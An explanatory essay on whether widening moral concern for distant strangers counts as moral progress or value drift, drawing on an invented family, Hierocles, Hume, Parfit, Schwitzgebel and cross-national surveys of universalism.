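# Whether growing concern for distant strangers is a value change worth preserving

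## What the question asks

Most people care more about their family than about their neighbours, and more about their neighbours than about people on another continent. Philosophers and psychologists use the term *moral circle* for the set of beings whose interests a person counts for their own sake. Many people today include living humans far away whom they will never meet, and care about them more than family-centred instinct or most older moralities would lead one to expect. They send money after earthquakes and feel some obligation to help when there is a famine abroad. Philosophers disagree about whether this is moral progress, a habit that rich and well-connected societies happen to produce, or both. The answer matters for how to treat concern for strangers when working out *extrapolated volition*, which is what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Some writers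 would use this to decide what a person or a society should aim at.

In an invented family, Mira is a nurse who gives a tenth of her pay to a charity that buys malaria nets for children abroad. Her grandmother was generous too, but only within her village. She paid a neighbour's school fees, fed the family next door through a bad winter and sat up with the sick. When the priest read out an appeal for a famine overseas, she felt sorry but saved her money for a widow in the village. The question is what changed between the two women, and whether a careful process for working out what this family would value on reflection should keep that change.

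Part of the difference may have nothing to do with values. Mira can send money across the world from her phone, and she has read about what a net does. *The Narrowing Circle*, an essay on the history of moral concern, quotes C. S. Lewis on a similar case: people stopped executing witches because they stopped believing in them, not because they became more merciful. If the grandmother had never heard of hungry people overseas, Mira's giving might be the old family generosity with better information. The story includes the priest's appeal to rule out that explanation. The grandmother knew about hungry people overseas, had a way to help them, and chose the widow. If we suppose that the two women really do care differently, the difference is a *value change*, the neutral term for any lasting change in what a person or society cares about. Whether it was value drift or a kind of learning is a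 separate question.

### Weights that fall with distance

A *distant stranger* is a living human who is far away, unrelated, unknown and unable to return a favour. Someone can be distant in some of these ways but not others. Peter Singer's *The Expanding Circle* (1981) treats British blood donors as a clear case of altruism toward strangers, since donors are unpaid and never learn who gets their blood. But the patient, though unknown to the donor, lives in the same country and relies on the same health service.

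*Moral weight* is how much a person would give up for one unit of benefit to someone, compared with the same benefit to someone close. If Mira would pay £1,000 to spare her own daughter a bout of malaria, £200 to spare a neighbour's child, and £20 to spare a child abroad she will never meet, then the neighbour's child has a weight of 0.2 and the child abroad a weight of 0.02. In this example, the grandmother also gives neighbours a weight of 0.2, but gives children abroad 0.002.

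Weights alone do not settle where the money goes, because a pound may do more good in one place than in another. By her own lights a giver does better to send a sum abroad whenever

w(stranger) × b(stranger) > w(neighbour) × b(neighbour),

where w is the weight and b is the benefit that the sum buys. Suppose it buys thirty times as much abroad as in the village. For Mira the comparison is 0.02 × 30 = 0.6 against 0.2, and she buys nets. For her grandmother it is 0.06 against 0.2, and the widow gets the coins. Mira's own daughter, at 1, would still come before either.

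The numbers are made up, but they illustrate how little we can infer about Mira from her giving. *Partiality* means giving some people more weight because of one's relation to them, while *impartiality* means giving equal weight to equal interests, whoever has them. Mira sends her money abroad but is still strongly partial, since she gives her neighbour's child ten times the weight of a child overseas. An impartial person would give everyone a weight of 1, but might still spend a good deal at home if the money did the most good there. Mira and her grandmother differ in how steeply the weight they give people falls with distance.

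Dividing people into those inside and those outside a moral circle would miss this. The grandmother felt sorry for the famine victims and would never have harmed one of them for gain, so they were already inside her circle, as they are inside Mira's. According to *Moral expansiveness short form*, Singer's original circle had beings either in or out, and early psychological studies used the same division. Researchers later doubted whether an in-or-out test could capture real moral concern, so they built the Moral Expansiveness Scale, on which people place each target in one of several rings.

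Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *People Who Identify with All of Humanity Make Less of a Moral Distinction…*, used a version of this scale to measure the slope. They asked 301 people in China to sort 18 human targets into four rings, scored from 3 for the innermost to 0 for outside the boundary, and then subtracted each person's average for the "fringe" targets from their average for the inner ones. The gap was smaller among people who identified more strongly with humanity as a whole (a correlation of −0.37). It was much more strongly correlated with concern for fringe targets (−0.89) than with concern for inner ones (0.19), so people differed mainly in how far their concern dropped at the edge. Part of that contrast is built in, because the gap is calculated from the two scores. The scale also records only what people profess, whereas a moral weight measures what they give up, and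 nobody in this survey had to give anything up.

Another task comes closer to a real choice. In *Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle* (2019), participants divided 100 "moral units" among 16 widening circles, from immediate family to all things in existence, so any unit given to strangers was unavailable to family. This resembles Mira's bank account, but it also rests on the assumption that people have a fixed amount of concern, and evidence on unusually generous people suggests that the amount need not be fixed. *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* (2025) compared ordinary people with "extraordinary altruists", who make large personal sacrifices to help strangers, and with effective altruists, who try to do the most good they can with their time and money. Both groups of altruists reported more concern than ordinary people did for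 every category of people beyond friends and family. For friends and family, the extraordinary altruists reported as much concern as ordinary people did, and the effective altruists reported less.

A weight is a ratio, so it doesn't show that difference. The stranger's weight goes up whether Mira comes to care more about strangers or less about her daughter. Her family would want to know which had happened, and so should anyone who asks whether the change was an improvement.

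### Where the picture comes from

The Stoic philosopher Hierocles, author of the *Elements of Ethics*, used the image of the rings around the second century to advise people on how to treat their relatives. The innermost ring holds a person's own mind and body. Parents, siblings, wife and children stand in the next, followed by wider kin, members of one's district and tribe, fellow citizens, people from nearby cities, people of the same ethnicity and finally the whole human race. Hierocles wanted his readers to treat the people in each ring as if they belonged one ring closer, and even to call cousins "brothers". He granted that distance in blood "will subtract something of goodwill" and asked for an effort against it. He also thought it the height of madness to court the friendship of strangers while neglecting one's own brothers. David Hume, in the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), treated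 weaker concern for more distant people as a fact about human nature. In the section *Of the origin of justice and property* he describes a "limited generosity" that goes first to ourselves, then to relations and acquaintances, and only weakly to strangers. In the section before it, *Justice, whether a natural or artificial virtue?*, he denies that there is any "love of mankind, merely as such", and says that our sense of duty follows the usual strength of our feelings. He thinks this is why we blame both a man who cares for nobody outside his family and one who puts a stranger ahead of them. By this standard the grandmother's priorities are about right and Mira risks giving strangers too much weight, although Hume also says that no character is more amiable than one whose bounty reaches "even to the greatest strangers". In 1869 the historian W. E. H. Lecky described a history of moral progress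 in which benevolence extends first to the family, then to a class, a nation, a coalition of nations, all humanity and at last the animals. Singer used that passage as the epigraph to his 1981 book, *The Expanding Circle*, whose title became the usual phrase in the modern debate, and argued that much of the widening came from reasoning.

Lecky's last step differs in kind from the ones before it. To move from humanity to animals is to count a new sort of being, and that raises questions which do not come up about a child abroad. Convergence Analysis' *Moral circles*, an essay from a research group, lists three grounds on which someone might give one being more concern than another: it may have a greater capacity for welfare, its interests may have a higher moral status, or one may be surer that it matters at all. These are live issues with ants or digital minds. They hardly arise between the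 child under Mira's net and the child next door, who can suffer equally and whose standing nobody in the family doubts. What is left is Mira's relation to each of them, and relation is not on the list. (Writers on animals often use "moral weight" for the first two of these grounds, that is, for something about the animal. Mira's weights are facts about Mira.)

Convergence Analysis also points out that concern can reach far in one direction and stop short in another. A person may care about all humans, including those not yet born, but about no animals. So how sharply someone's concern for living people falls with distance does not tell us what else is in their circle. The circle has also lost members. *The Narrowing Circle* argues that believers in an ever-expanding circle overlook everything that has dropped out of it, above all the gods, along with sacred places and graves. The grandmother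 may have felt that she owed something to the village saint and to her dead, and Mira may feel nothing of the kind. If so, it is hard to say which woman has the larger circle, but we can still tell which of them gives more weight to a living child overseas, and the question is only about that change.

### Three questions about one change

The question covers whether the change is good, whether the way it came about counts against it, and what a process of idealised reflection should do with it. People often treat these as one question, partly because of an older disagreement about what "good" could mean. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks, so in their view Mira may have noticed something about children abroad that her grandmother missed. Antirealists deny that such truths exist, but many still call some changes better than others, by standards that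 people hold or would come to hold.

On either view, a good change can have a poor origin. Suppose Mira's giving began at school, with a film that a charity had edited to make children cry. The same techniques would have worked for a worthless cause, so her reaction to the film is no evidence that the cause was good, but the nets still protect children. A bad change can also have a good origin. Suppose a cousin reasons his way to complete impartiality over several years, checking each premise, and then leaves his sick brother to the care of the parish because the money does more good elsewhere. He reasoned carefully, but Hierocles would have called the result madness, and many people would agree.

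The answer about idealised reflection can differ from both, because it depends on whose values are included and what test they must pass. If the process keeps only values the whole family would agree on, and the grandmother would never accept Mira's concern for strangers however long she thought about it, then the process excludes that concern, even though nobody has shown that it was bad or badly founded. If the process keeps whatever Mira herself would endorse, it may keep her concern only because the upbringing that gave it to her also shaped the standards she judges it by.

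Some antirealists would close one of these gaps by defining "good" as whatever people would endorse after ideal reflection. Asking whether the change is good would then mean asking whether it would survive that reflection. They would still have to say whose reflection counts, Mira's or her grandmother's, and what to do if the two never agree.

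## How drift differs from learning

Mira's grandmother might say that Mira has forgotten who comes first. Mira might answer that she has learned something her grandmother had no chance to learn. They agree that Mira's values changed and disagree about what changed them. *Value drift* is a value change that did not come about through better information or better reasons. A *correction* is a value change that did. Neither definition mentions whether the new values are good ones. If a charity's film happened to push Mira towards the right view of children abroad, that was still drift. (Usage varies. Some writers call any change of values drift, and effective altruists often use the phrase only for people who lose interest in helping others.)

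Calling a change *corruption* implies that the later values are worse. *Maturing* loosely covers the changes that come with age and experience, and most real cases involve both. If Mira cares more about strangers at forty because she has nursed patients from many countries and seen that they fear and grieve as her neighbours do, she has corrected her values. If she cares more only because she has softened with age, she has drifted, even if her family likes the result.

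Mira's behaviour can change without any change in her values. If she loses her job and stops giving, only her circumstances have changed. If the bank cancels her standing order and she never gets round to setting up a new one, she has failed to act on values she still holds. Her donations would fall in the same way if she had stopped caring, so someone who tracked only her donations could not distinguish the three cases.

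In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes a less obvious kind of change. Between the ages of 7 and 24, he wanted most of all to be a poet. He later lost the desire, but he never decided that poetry mattered any less. Many things are worth caring about, and a person can care strongly about only a few. If Mira's interest moved in this way from malaria nets to the roof of the village church, she would have drifted without changing her mind about children abroad.

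### Facts and weights

In their entry on preferences for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sven Ove Hansson and Till Grüne-Yanoff separate preference changes that come from new beliefs from those that come from new basic evaluations. A woman who buys fluoride toothpaste because she thinks fluoride prevents cavities may give it up when she stops thinking so, but she wanted sound teeth all along. A 1977 model by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey makes the first kind of change precise. Give every way the world might turn out, w, a fixed value u(w). The value of an action X is then the average over the ways things might go if she does X, weighted by their probabilities:

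U(X) = Σ P(w | X) × u(w).

New information changes the probabilities P and leaves u alone. A change in basic evaluations is a change in u itself.

Mira's estimate of how much good a pound does is a belief, and the weight she gives a stranger is a value. Her grandmother, with weights of 0.2 for neighbours and 0.002 for children abroad, would send money overseas only if it did more than a hundred times as much good there. If someone convinced her that it did 150 times as much, she would compare 0.002 × 150 = 0.3 with 0.2 and buy nets too, without any change in her values. Mira could likewise have her grandmother's weights and still give as she does now, if she believed the higher figure. To find out whether Mira has only learned that nets are cheap and effective, the family would have to ask both women where they would send a pound if they were certain it did thirty times as much good abroad.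 If both said abroad, there would be no value change to argue about.

The weights themselves can depend on beliefs. Perhaps the grandmother cared less about children overseas partly because she thought that mothers there, who lose so many children, grieve less for each one. If she learned that this was false, she might give those children more weight. We can picture a person's values as weights that a mapping produces from their beliefs. The grandmother's mapping stays the same but receives a truer belief, so the change is a correction. If a liar had convinced Mira of the false belief about mothers' grief, her mapping would also have stayed the same, but the change would be drift because worse information caused it.

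It is harder to say when a change in the mapping counts as a correction. Mira might notice that she gives full neighbourly weight to village children she has never met, and find no reason to treat an unknown child overseas differently. That looks like learning, though she has learned a fact about her own reasons. On a view that goes back to Hume, a preference can be criticised as irrational only if it conflicts with other preferences or rests on a false belief, so any other change in a basic weight would be drift. Some philosophers reply that people also have preferences about their preferences. A smoker may wish not to want cigarettes, and Mira may wish that she cared more about strangers. If her concern then grew, it would move closer to a standard of her own. An antirealist could then call some changes in basic weights corrections, provided the wish is not itself a product of drift.

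The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker took the opposite view in 1977, arguing that most apparent changes of taste are really changes in information, prices and income. They applied this to addiction, fashion and the effects of advertising. Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff doubt that belief change can explain every case, since the formal models of it work only under strong conditions. The theory is also too easy to save by inventing beliefs. We could explain the grandmother's choice by supposing that she thought all overseas appeals were swindles, but we would need evidence that she did.

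### Four hard cases

In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines offering Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. Gandhi refuses because he does not want people to die. The pill would change his values without teaching him anything, so it is a clear case of drift. Alexander then offers a weaker pill, which makes Gandhi only one per cent less reluctant to kill. Gandhi could take it, give the million to charity and probably save lives. If he were at first willing to take only five such pills, he would mind killing slightly less after the fifth and be willing to take another five. He would approve of the next few pills at each stage, and would eventually be killing people in the streets of Delhi.

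So a series of changes can be drift even if the person agrees to every step. The case also shows that a reason to adopt a value can differ from a reason to think it is right. The money gives Gandhi a good reason to take the first pill, but no reason to think that killing matters less. If Mira's hospital promoted nurses who gave to charity, she would have a reason to make herself care about strangers, but no reason to think that they matter more than she had supposed. Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff report a similar example from the philosopher Elijah Millgram. A car salesman trains himself to like useless accessories so that he can sell them. When he loses his job and the dealer offers him a car full of them, he chooses not to act on the liking because he remembers how he got it.

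Parfit's best-known case of value change concerns a young nobleman in nineteenth-century Russia who will inherit vast estates in several years. As a socialist, he plans to give the land to the peasants. He knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it. He makes her promise never to agree, even if he begs her, and tells her to regard any husband who asks as "his corrupted later self". In middle age he does ask. Parfit thinks the wife could plausibly refuse, reasoning that she made her promise to the young man she married and that the older man cannot release her from it.

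Whether the nobleman drifted depends on why his ideals faded, which we are not told. He may have grown used to comfort and to the company of other landowners. Or he may have visited estates where the peasants received land without tools or credit and lost it to moneylenders within five years. In that case he would have corrected his views, at least about how to help peasants. His document gives the land away in both cases, so the safeguard against drift also makes it harder for him to act on anything he learns.

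Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that the case fails even on Parfit's own view of persons. If the middle-aged man is a different self, the young man was signing away somebody else's inheritance, and Parfit accepts that nobody can bind another self by a promise. The wife, too, may no longer be the self who promised twenty years earlier. Beck is mostly discussing promises, but one of his points also applies to values. The husband has lost his socialism but kept many of his memories, character traits and projects. Someone who changes one value usually keeps many others and can use them to ask whether the change was reasonable, as Gandhi could after one pill, though perhaps not after ninety.

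With a religious convert, people disagree about what counts as a better reason. Suppose Mira's uncle comes to believe that all human beings are children of one God, and starts sending money to a hospital overseas. His mapping from beliefs to values may be the same as before, since he always thought that people should help their family and now thinks his family includes everyone. He will call this a correction, while an atheist will call it drift because the evidence for his new belief seems poor to them. The definition does not settle their dispute, but it narrows it to whether his evidence was good. If he joined the congregation for company and picked up its values that way, even a fellow believer should say that he drifted.

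Parents often say that having a child made them softer towards children everywhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* entry discusses experiences, such as falling in love, that both teach people something they could not have known otherwise and change what they care about. The change in values may result from the new knowledge or merely accompany it. A new father may take a stranger's loss more seriously because he now understands what it would be like to watch a child fall ill. He may also be more easily moved because he is short of sleep. Only the first of these is learning, and if he starts making a regular donation, he may be unable to tell how much each contributed. Ullmann-Margalit (2006) argues in *Big Decisions* that decision theory applies only to ordinary, middle-sized choices. Parenthood seems a likely exception, because the choice can alter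 the values by which the parent will later judge it.

### Judging the past by the present

Anyone who reaches these verdicts already has values. Parfit compares this to belief. A person can honestly say "this is true, but I used not to believe it", but not "this is true, but I do not believe it". Similarly, a person has to act on the values she accepts now. Even if she expects to grow wiser, she cannot defer to a particular future opinion without in effect adopting it today. But this argument supports the grandmother's loyalty to her own values just as well. Parfit admits to feeling pulled both ways, because it seems arrogant to assume that one's own values are the best, but absurd to say that one must not value more what one values more.

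The same difficulty affects judgements about history. Lewry and colleagues note in *Lay Theories of Moral Progress* that many people think the world is morally better than it used to be and expect it to keep improving. People might well think so even if values had changed at random. Suppose a society has ten yes-or-no values, and one of them, chosen at random, flips in each generation. The last generation looks back and judges its ancestors by how many of its ten values they shared.

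The generation before the latest one agrees with it on nine values out of ten, or 90 per cent. Two generations back, there is a one-in-ten chance that the second flip undid the first, which gives full agreement; otherwise agreement is 80 per cent, so the average is 82. In general, if expected agreement at one generation is a, it is 0.9a + 0.1(1 − a) at the generation before, and ½(1 + 0.8ᵏ) k generations back. This gives 76, 70 and 66 per cent at three, four and five generations back. The process favours no value over its opposite, yet in chronological order agreement rises from 66 per cent to 70, 76, 82, 90 and finally 100, which looks like a steady approach to the truth.

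The first generation could call the same history a decline, because it would see its descendants' agreement with its own values fall to 90, 82 and then 76 per cent. Old people often complain about the young in this way.

In *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*, Karnofsky answers readers who accused him of circular reasoning. He had recommended making ethical choices that would still look good after a great deal of moral progress, and they replied that later generations will simply have different opinions. Karnofsky says that by progress he meant changes that a person considers improvements for a good reason, for example because they result from better knowledge and reasoning, and not just any change that happens to come. He expects most people to count the growing acceptance of homosexuality as progress in this sense. This definition avoids the circularity, since the future is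 no longer right merely because it comes later, but it doesn't tell us which past changes qualify. People in the society with ten random values would also have a list of changes that seemed to them obvious improvements.

Some values may have improved while others have only changed. Many of the changes that people now call progress benefited those whom others used to treat badly. Most people in 1700 would have agreed that a particular slave would be better off free, so abolition was a gain for the slave by the standards of both that time and ours. The past and the present share no such standard for how much time to spend with second cousins, whether to defend one's honour in person or leave it to the courts, or how to balance pride against humility. On these matters our ancestors would think that we have degenerated, and we may think the same of our descendants. If this is right, we can hope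 for more progress by shared standards, but should also expect values to keep drifting where no such standard exists.

But a slave owner could agree that the slave would gain and still defend slavery, because he gave his own interests more weight. The shared standard doesn't settle how much weight each person's interests should get. Mira's grandmother also accepted that famine relief would help the hungry, and still put the widow first. Growing concern for strangers therefore belongs partly to each group, because it brings benefits that nearly everyone recognises but also lowers the priority of kin and neighbours, which people in the past would consider a change for the worse.

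### Telling a random walk from a trend

The shape of the curve may help distinguish drift from learning. A second imaginary society began ten generations ago with, on average, half of its ten values right. Each generation re-examines one value, chosen at random, and corrects it if it is wrong. The last generation again compares its ancestors' values with its own.

| Generations before the last | 10 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
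|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, random flips | 55% | 66% | 70% | 76% | 82% | 90% |
| Agreement, gradual correction | 67% | 88% | 91% | 94% | 96% | 98% |

Both societies seem to move towards present values. The approach speeds up towards the end if values flip at random, and slows down if they are corrected, because fewer errors remain. A historian could look for this difference, but it would be a reliable sign only if values changed at a steady pace. The approach could also speed up in a society that corrects its values, if it had recently begun to examine them much faster.

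The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel proposes a more direct test in *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?* (2025). He imagines 26 values, A to Z, on which each culture has a score between −1 and +1. A culture at +0.8 on racial equality treats it as a great good, and one at −0.3 thinks that people ought to favour their own race. Under his Random Walk Theory, the scores change randomly. Under his Arc of History Theory, each value has a correct score, and cultures tend to move towards it over long periods. If the correct score is +0.8, a culture that is already there should stay nearby or come back, and one that starts at −0.6 should climb, with some setbacks. Schwitzgebel calls such values magnetic. In a random walk, no score is hard to leave, and if a score rises over time in one culture, it should be as likely to fall as to rise in another.

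Suppose that historians could classify 200 societies by whether people thought they owed anything to strangers abroad, and that half said yes and half said no. If a tenth of the societies changed their answer at random in each generation, about ten would switch in each direction. If societies instead tended to move towards "yes", perhaps fifteen would switch to "yes" and two to "no". A historian can count these switches without deciding which answer is correct, so the result, unlike the agreement figures, does not depend on present-day values.

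The count would be hard to do well. A commenter on Schwitzgebel's essay pointed out that a random walk with momentum, in which each step tends to repeat the last, can look like a trend for a very long time. Schwitzgebel agreed, and said this is why comparisons between cultures may be more useful than the history of any one of them. But cultures copy and conquer each other, so they are not independent cases. If one empire set up the same schools in forty countries, and all forty later came to care more about strangers, that would be closer to one observation than to forty.

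Even a real trend need not be a moral one. Schwitzgebel credits François Kammerer with suggesting that capitalism might push every culture in the same direction, which would give history an arc, but not a moral one. Another commenter suggested that larger cooperating groups outcompete smaller ones, so that loyalty widens from the clan to the tribe, the nation and eventually humanity. Schwitzgebel replied that formal models of this exist and that it could work under certain assumptions. In that case, the consistent spread of concern for strangers would still be drift, because it would have resulted from the success of the groups that had this concern, regardless of anyone's reasons.

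Counting the societies that have come to care more about distant strangers can provide evidence against a random walk, but it cannot show that people have learned anything. For that, we would need to know what changed individual minds. A school could give one class a sound argument for caring about children abroad and another class an obviously flawed argument for the same conclusion. If both classes came to care more, and by the same amount, the quality of the reasoning had little to do with the change.

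## How far human concern reaches, and how much it varies

To say that concern for strangers has grown, we need some idea of where it started. Mira's grandmother might say that it isn't natural to worry about people on the other side of the world. She could mean that evolution did not equip people to do it, that most people don't do it, or that nobody does it unless taught. Any of these could be true while the others are false. Almost every adult in Britain can read, but only because someone taught them. About one person in ten is left-handed, though nobody teaches it. The capacity for language evolved, but a child who never hears a language won't speak one.

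People easily confuse these meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009) describes a study in which philosophers gave people accounts of birdsong. The accounts varied in whether the song developed regardless of the bird's surroundings, whether all birds of the species sang it, and whether it served a purpose. Each feature alone made people more willing to call the song innate. Scientists who later filled in the same questionnaire answered much as laypeople had. People were also less willing to call a behaviour innate if it was morally bad, so someone who admires Mira's giving may be more willing to call it innate than someone who thinks she neglects the village. Griffiths (2001), in *What is Innateness?*, calls the concept "irretrievably confused". It is safer to ask separately whether a behaviour evolved, whether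 it is typical, and whether it is taught.

### What evolution would lead us to expect

A gene that makes its bearer help relatives can spread even if helping is costly, because relatives often carry copies of the same gene. Biologists call this *kin selection*. In the usual formula the gene spreads when

r × b > c,

where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the relative and r is how closely the two are related: a half for full siblings, an eighth for first cousins. Helping a sister pays if it does her more than twice as much good as it costs, and helping a cousin pays if it does more than eight times as much. For an unrelated person r is zero, and no benefit is large enough.

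*Reciprocity* can extend help beyond the family. Feeding a neighbour through a bad winter benefits the giver overall if the neighbour is likely enough to return the favour. If the chance of getting an equal favour back is one in four, the food has to be worth more than four times as much to the neighbour as to the giver. *Parochial altruism* is a willingness to make sacrifices for one's own group combined with hostility to outsiders. In some models the two evolve together, because groups whose members fight for one another win more wars.

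None of this gives anyone an evolutionary reason to help a distant stranger, but concern for strangers could still come from dispositions that helped our ancestors' genes to spread, even if the concern itself never did. Natural selection works with rough cues. Our ancestors could not tell directly who shared their genes, but a crying child within earshot probably belonged to a relative or a neighbour, so an urge to comfort crying children would have served well enough. The same urge also responds to a film of a child crying in another country. Similarly, people who adopt a baby come to love it, though it carries none of their genes.

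Everyday life shows signs of such a disposition. The narrator of Catherine Wilson's *Metaethics from a First Person Standpoint* (2016) notices that she cringes when a stranger is about to trip, and that nobody taught her to. She adds that people build hospitals, fire services and courts to help those they don't know, and that we regard someone unmoved by other people's suffering as impaired. The institutions are weaker evidence than the cringe because they depend on a great deal of teaching and taxation, but the cringe is a response to someone in plain view. Wilson's narrator admits that much of the time she is indifferent to strangers, that people often fear them, and that caring about them as she cares about her family would take far more effort. Unlike her relatives, hungry people overseas do not stand in front of her and ask for things.

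### Dividing $1,000 with a stranger

The best evidence on what is typical comes from a survey reported in *Universalism* (Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden, 2025). It was part of the 2020 Gallup World Poll and covered about 64,000 people in 60 countries, which together hold 85 per cent of the world's population. Interviewers asked respondents, mostly by telephone, to imagine that they had earned $1,000 (or a comparable sum in local currency) and had to divide all of it between two other people with the same standard of living. One belonged to one of the respondent's own groups, and the other was a random stranger from the same country. Each respondent answered two of five versions of this question, in which the group member was a relative, a friend, a neighbour, someone of their religion or someone of their ethnic background. A last question asked them to divide the money between a random compatriot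 and a random person from anywhere in the world.

In this research, *universalism* is how equally someone splits the money between the two recipients. On average, respondents gave about 63 per cent to the closer person and 37 per cent to the more distant one. They favoured family most in 55 of the 60 countries, and friends next in most countries. People who shared only their religion or ethnic background got a smaller advantage, but respondents favoured compatriots over foreigners fairly strongly, even though they knew neither.

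Half of the respondents were asked what they thought was *morally right*, and they gave the closer person only 0.6 percentage points less than the other respondents did. This suggests that most of those who favoured their own thought it was the right thing to do, much as Hume would have expected. Telling people to assume that the two recipients were equally good also made no clear difference, so the preference does not seem to come from a belief that strangers deserve less.

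Individuals varied widely around these averages. About a quarter of respondents split the money equally every time, while 17 per cent gave the more distant person a fifth of it or less. National averages ranged from about 26 per cent for the more distant person in China, India and Israel to 46 per cent in Ethiopia, but country accounted for only 8.4 per cent of the variation in scores. Some of the remaining variation is error, since nobody answered more than three of these questions, but a good deal of it must be real disagreement between people in the same country. A family with views as different as Mira's and her grandmother's would not be unusual. Their ages would explain little of the difference, since an 80-year-old gave the more distant person, on average, only $47 less of the $1,000 than a 20-year-old did. A single survey also cannot show whether older people became less universalist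 with age or always were.

### Where people are more universalist

Cappelen and colleagues found that richer countries tended to be slightly less universalist, contrary to one popular theory. This difference came entirely from the questions about people within one country. National income had almost no correlation (−0.01) with how people divided money between compatriots and foreigners. In rich Western countries, graduates were more universalist than other people, but in poorer countries they were less so.

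Other features of a society did correlate with universalism. Where production depends on the extended family, loyalty to relatives is economically useful, so parents have reason to instil it. Irrigated farming may work similarly, because farmers need their neighbours to build and maintain a large irrigation system, whereas those who rely on rain can manage more independently. According to the historical argument about Christianity, the Western Church broke up extended families, which should have made people more universalist. The country-level correlations fit all of these theories, especially after the researchers adjusted for income per head.

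| Feature of the country | Correlation with universalism | Adjusted for income per head |
|---|---|---|
| Tight kinship among ancestors | −0.18 | −0.42 |
| Cousin marriage today | −0.32 | −0.44 |
| Irrigation among ancestors | −0.33 | −0.38 |
| Share of Christians | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Democracy | 0.22 | 0.42 |

Because the data cover at most 60 countries and these features tend to occur together, the correlations cannot show which of them, if any, made people more universalist. Cappelen and colleagues examined democracy further, using the fact that countries became democratic, or stopped being so, at different times. In some countries, the young have therefore spent more of their lives under democracy than the old, and in others less. Among people of the same age, and allowing for the country they lived in, those with more experience of democracy were more universalist. The effect was small.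 The researchers estimated that spending a lifetime at the top of a ten-point democracy scale, rather than at the bottom, would move about $38 of the $1,000 to the more distant person.

They found a similar pattern among 2,741 migrants, comparing those who lived in the same country but came from more or less democratic ones. But among the migrants, democracy at home predicted only how they treated strangers within a country. It had no clear relation to how they treated foreigners. In the comparison of age groups, the evidence about foreigners was also weak once the researchers allowed for factors such as income and education. Voting alongside fellow citizens may teach people to treat those citizens alike, but there is much less evidence that it teaches them to care about people overseas.

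### What the task can and cannot measure

No one in the survey gave away real money. An earlier study in the United States found that answers to such questions matched choices made with real money, and that universalists gave less to local organisations and more to national and international ones. Most of the other countries have no such check. People may also want to sound fair to an interviewer, more so in some cultures than in others.

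Cappelen and colleagues also reversed the answers of 6.8 per cent of respondents. Some people had given more to the stranger than to their own relative or friend, and those in this group who gave strangers the most were the least likely to say they had helped one in the past month. The researchers concluded that many had misunderstood the question or that interviewers had recorded the answers the wrong way round. Most results barely change without the reversal, but the finding that compares age groups' experience of democracy is no longer statistically significant.

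Other doubts concern the wording. Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne (2026), in *How to properly measure moral universalism*, mainly criticise a 2022 American survey that used the same kind of task and told people to assume that the recipients had the same income. A dollar buys more in Ethiopia than in Ohio, so a respondent might give the American more to make up for the difference in prices. People with equal incomes can also differ greatly in savings and property. Since few Ugandans earn as much as a typical American, respondents may have pictured a Canadian or a French person when asked about a stranger from anywhere in the world. The global survey largely avoids these problems because it asked people to assume the same standard of living. It is still open to the objection that two people with the same standard of living can rank very differently in their own societies. An income of $20,000 is near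 the bottom in the United States and near the top in Uganda, and some respondents may care about that.

Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne also point out that a "random stranger" may belong to the respondent's own group. About 70 per cent of Americans are Christians. Suppose an American Christian gives fellow Christians a weight of 1 and everyone else 0.5. A random American then has an expected weight of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, so the respondent will look far less partial than they are. This may partly explain why people seemed to favour their co-religionists so much less than their families. The same effect should make people in China and India look more universalist towards foreigners, since more than one in six people in the world is Chinese and about as many are Indian. Both countries still ranked near the bottom, so this flaw cannot explain their position.

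A deeper limit is that the answers do not reveal moral weights. The simplest version of the researchers' model assumes that the recipients have only the gift to live on. Under that assumption, someone who gives $634 to a friend and $366 to a stranger gives the stranger a weight of 366/634, or 0.58, relative to the friend. If both recipients already spend $20,000 a year, the same division implies a weight of 20,366/20,634, or 0.99, because a few hundred dollars hardly changes how much either of them needs another dollar. The task can therefore be used to rank people by how universalist they are, but not to measure how steeply anyone's concern falls with distance.

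It also leaves out how much a person cares about others in total. Mira gives a child abroad a tenth of the weight she gives a neighbour's child, so on the simplest reading she would split $1,000 by giving $909 to the neighbour's child and $91 to the child abroad. Answers like that would put her among the least universalist sixth of the respondents, although she gives away a tenth of her pay. Someone who never gives money away could split the imaginary money equally and count as fully universalist.

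### Inner and outer rings in China

China's low score makes it worth a closer look. The sociologist Fei Xiaotong compared Chinese society to the ripples from a stone thrown into a lake, an image very close to Hierocles' rings. In the first survey by Zhao and colleagues, average concern on a scale from 0 to 3 was 2.86 for family and close friends, 2.23 for groups such as co-workers, neighbours and fellow citizens, 1.57 for the fringe, and 0.18 for murderers, terrorists and child molesters. The gap between inner and outer rings was smaller among people who identified with all humanity. The team ran three more studies on the same subject.

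Foreigners were in the fringe, along with refugees, people of other religions, homosexual people and people with a mental illness. Some of these people may live next door, so the gap between family and fringe reflects stigma as well as distance. Foreigners also rank low outside China. *Moral Circle Expansionism*, part of a series of essays on effective altruism, sorts the results of a 2021 survey into rings. Strangers from one's own country share a ring with dogs, and foreigners are one ring further out, with wild animals. By the essay's own account, the boundaries between the rings are somewhat arbitrary.

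In two further surveys, of 303 and 297 people, those who identified more with humanity again showed a smaller gap, though the correlations were weaker than in the first survey (−0.27 and −0.25). In the remaining study, 76 people looked at a picture of the Earth and read a text about the human family, while 75 looked at a blank picture and read about the colour white. The average gap was 1.20 in the first group and 1.58 in the second. That is a large difference for a few minutes' reading, but the first group had also just answered a question about how they would "uphold the human family", and could probably guess which answers the researchers wanted. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the effect may be temporary.

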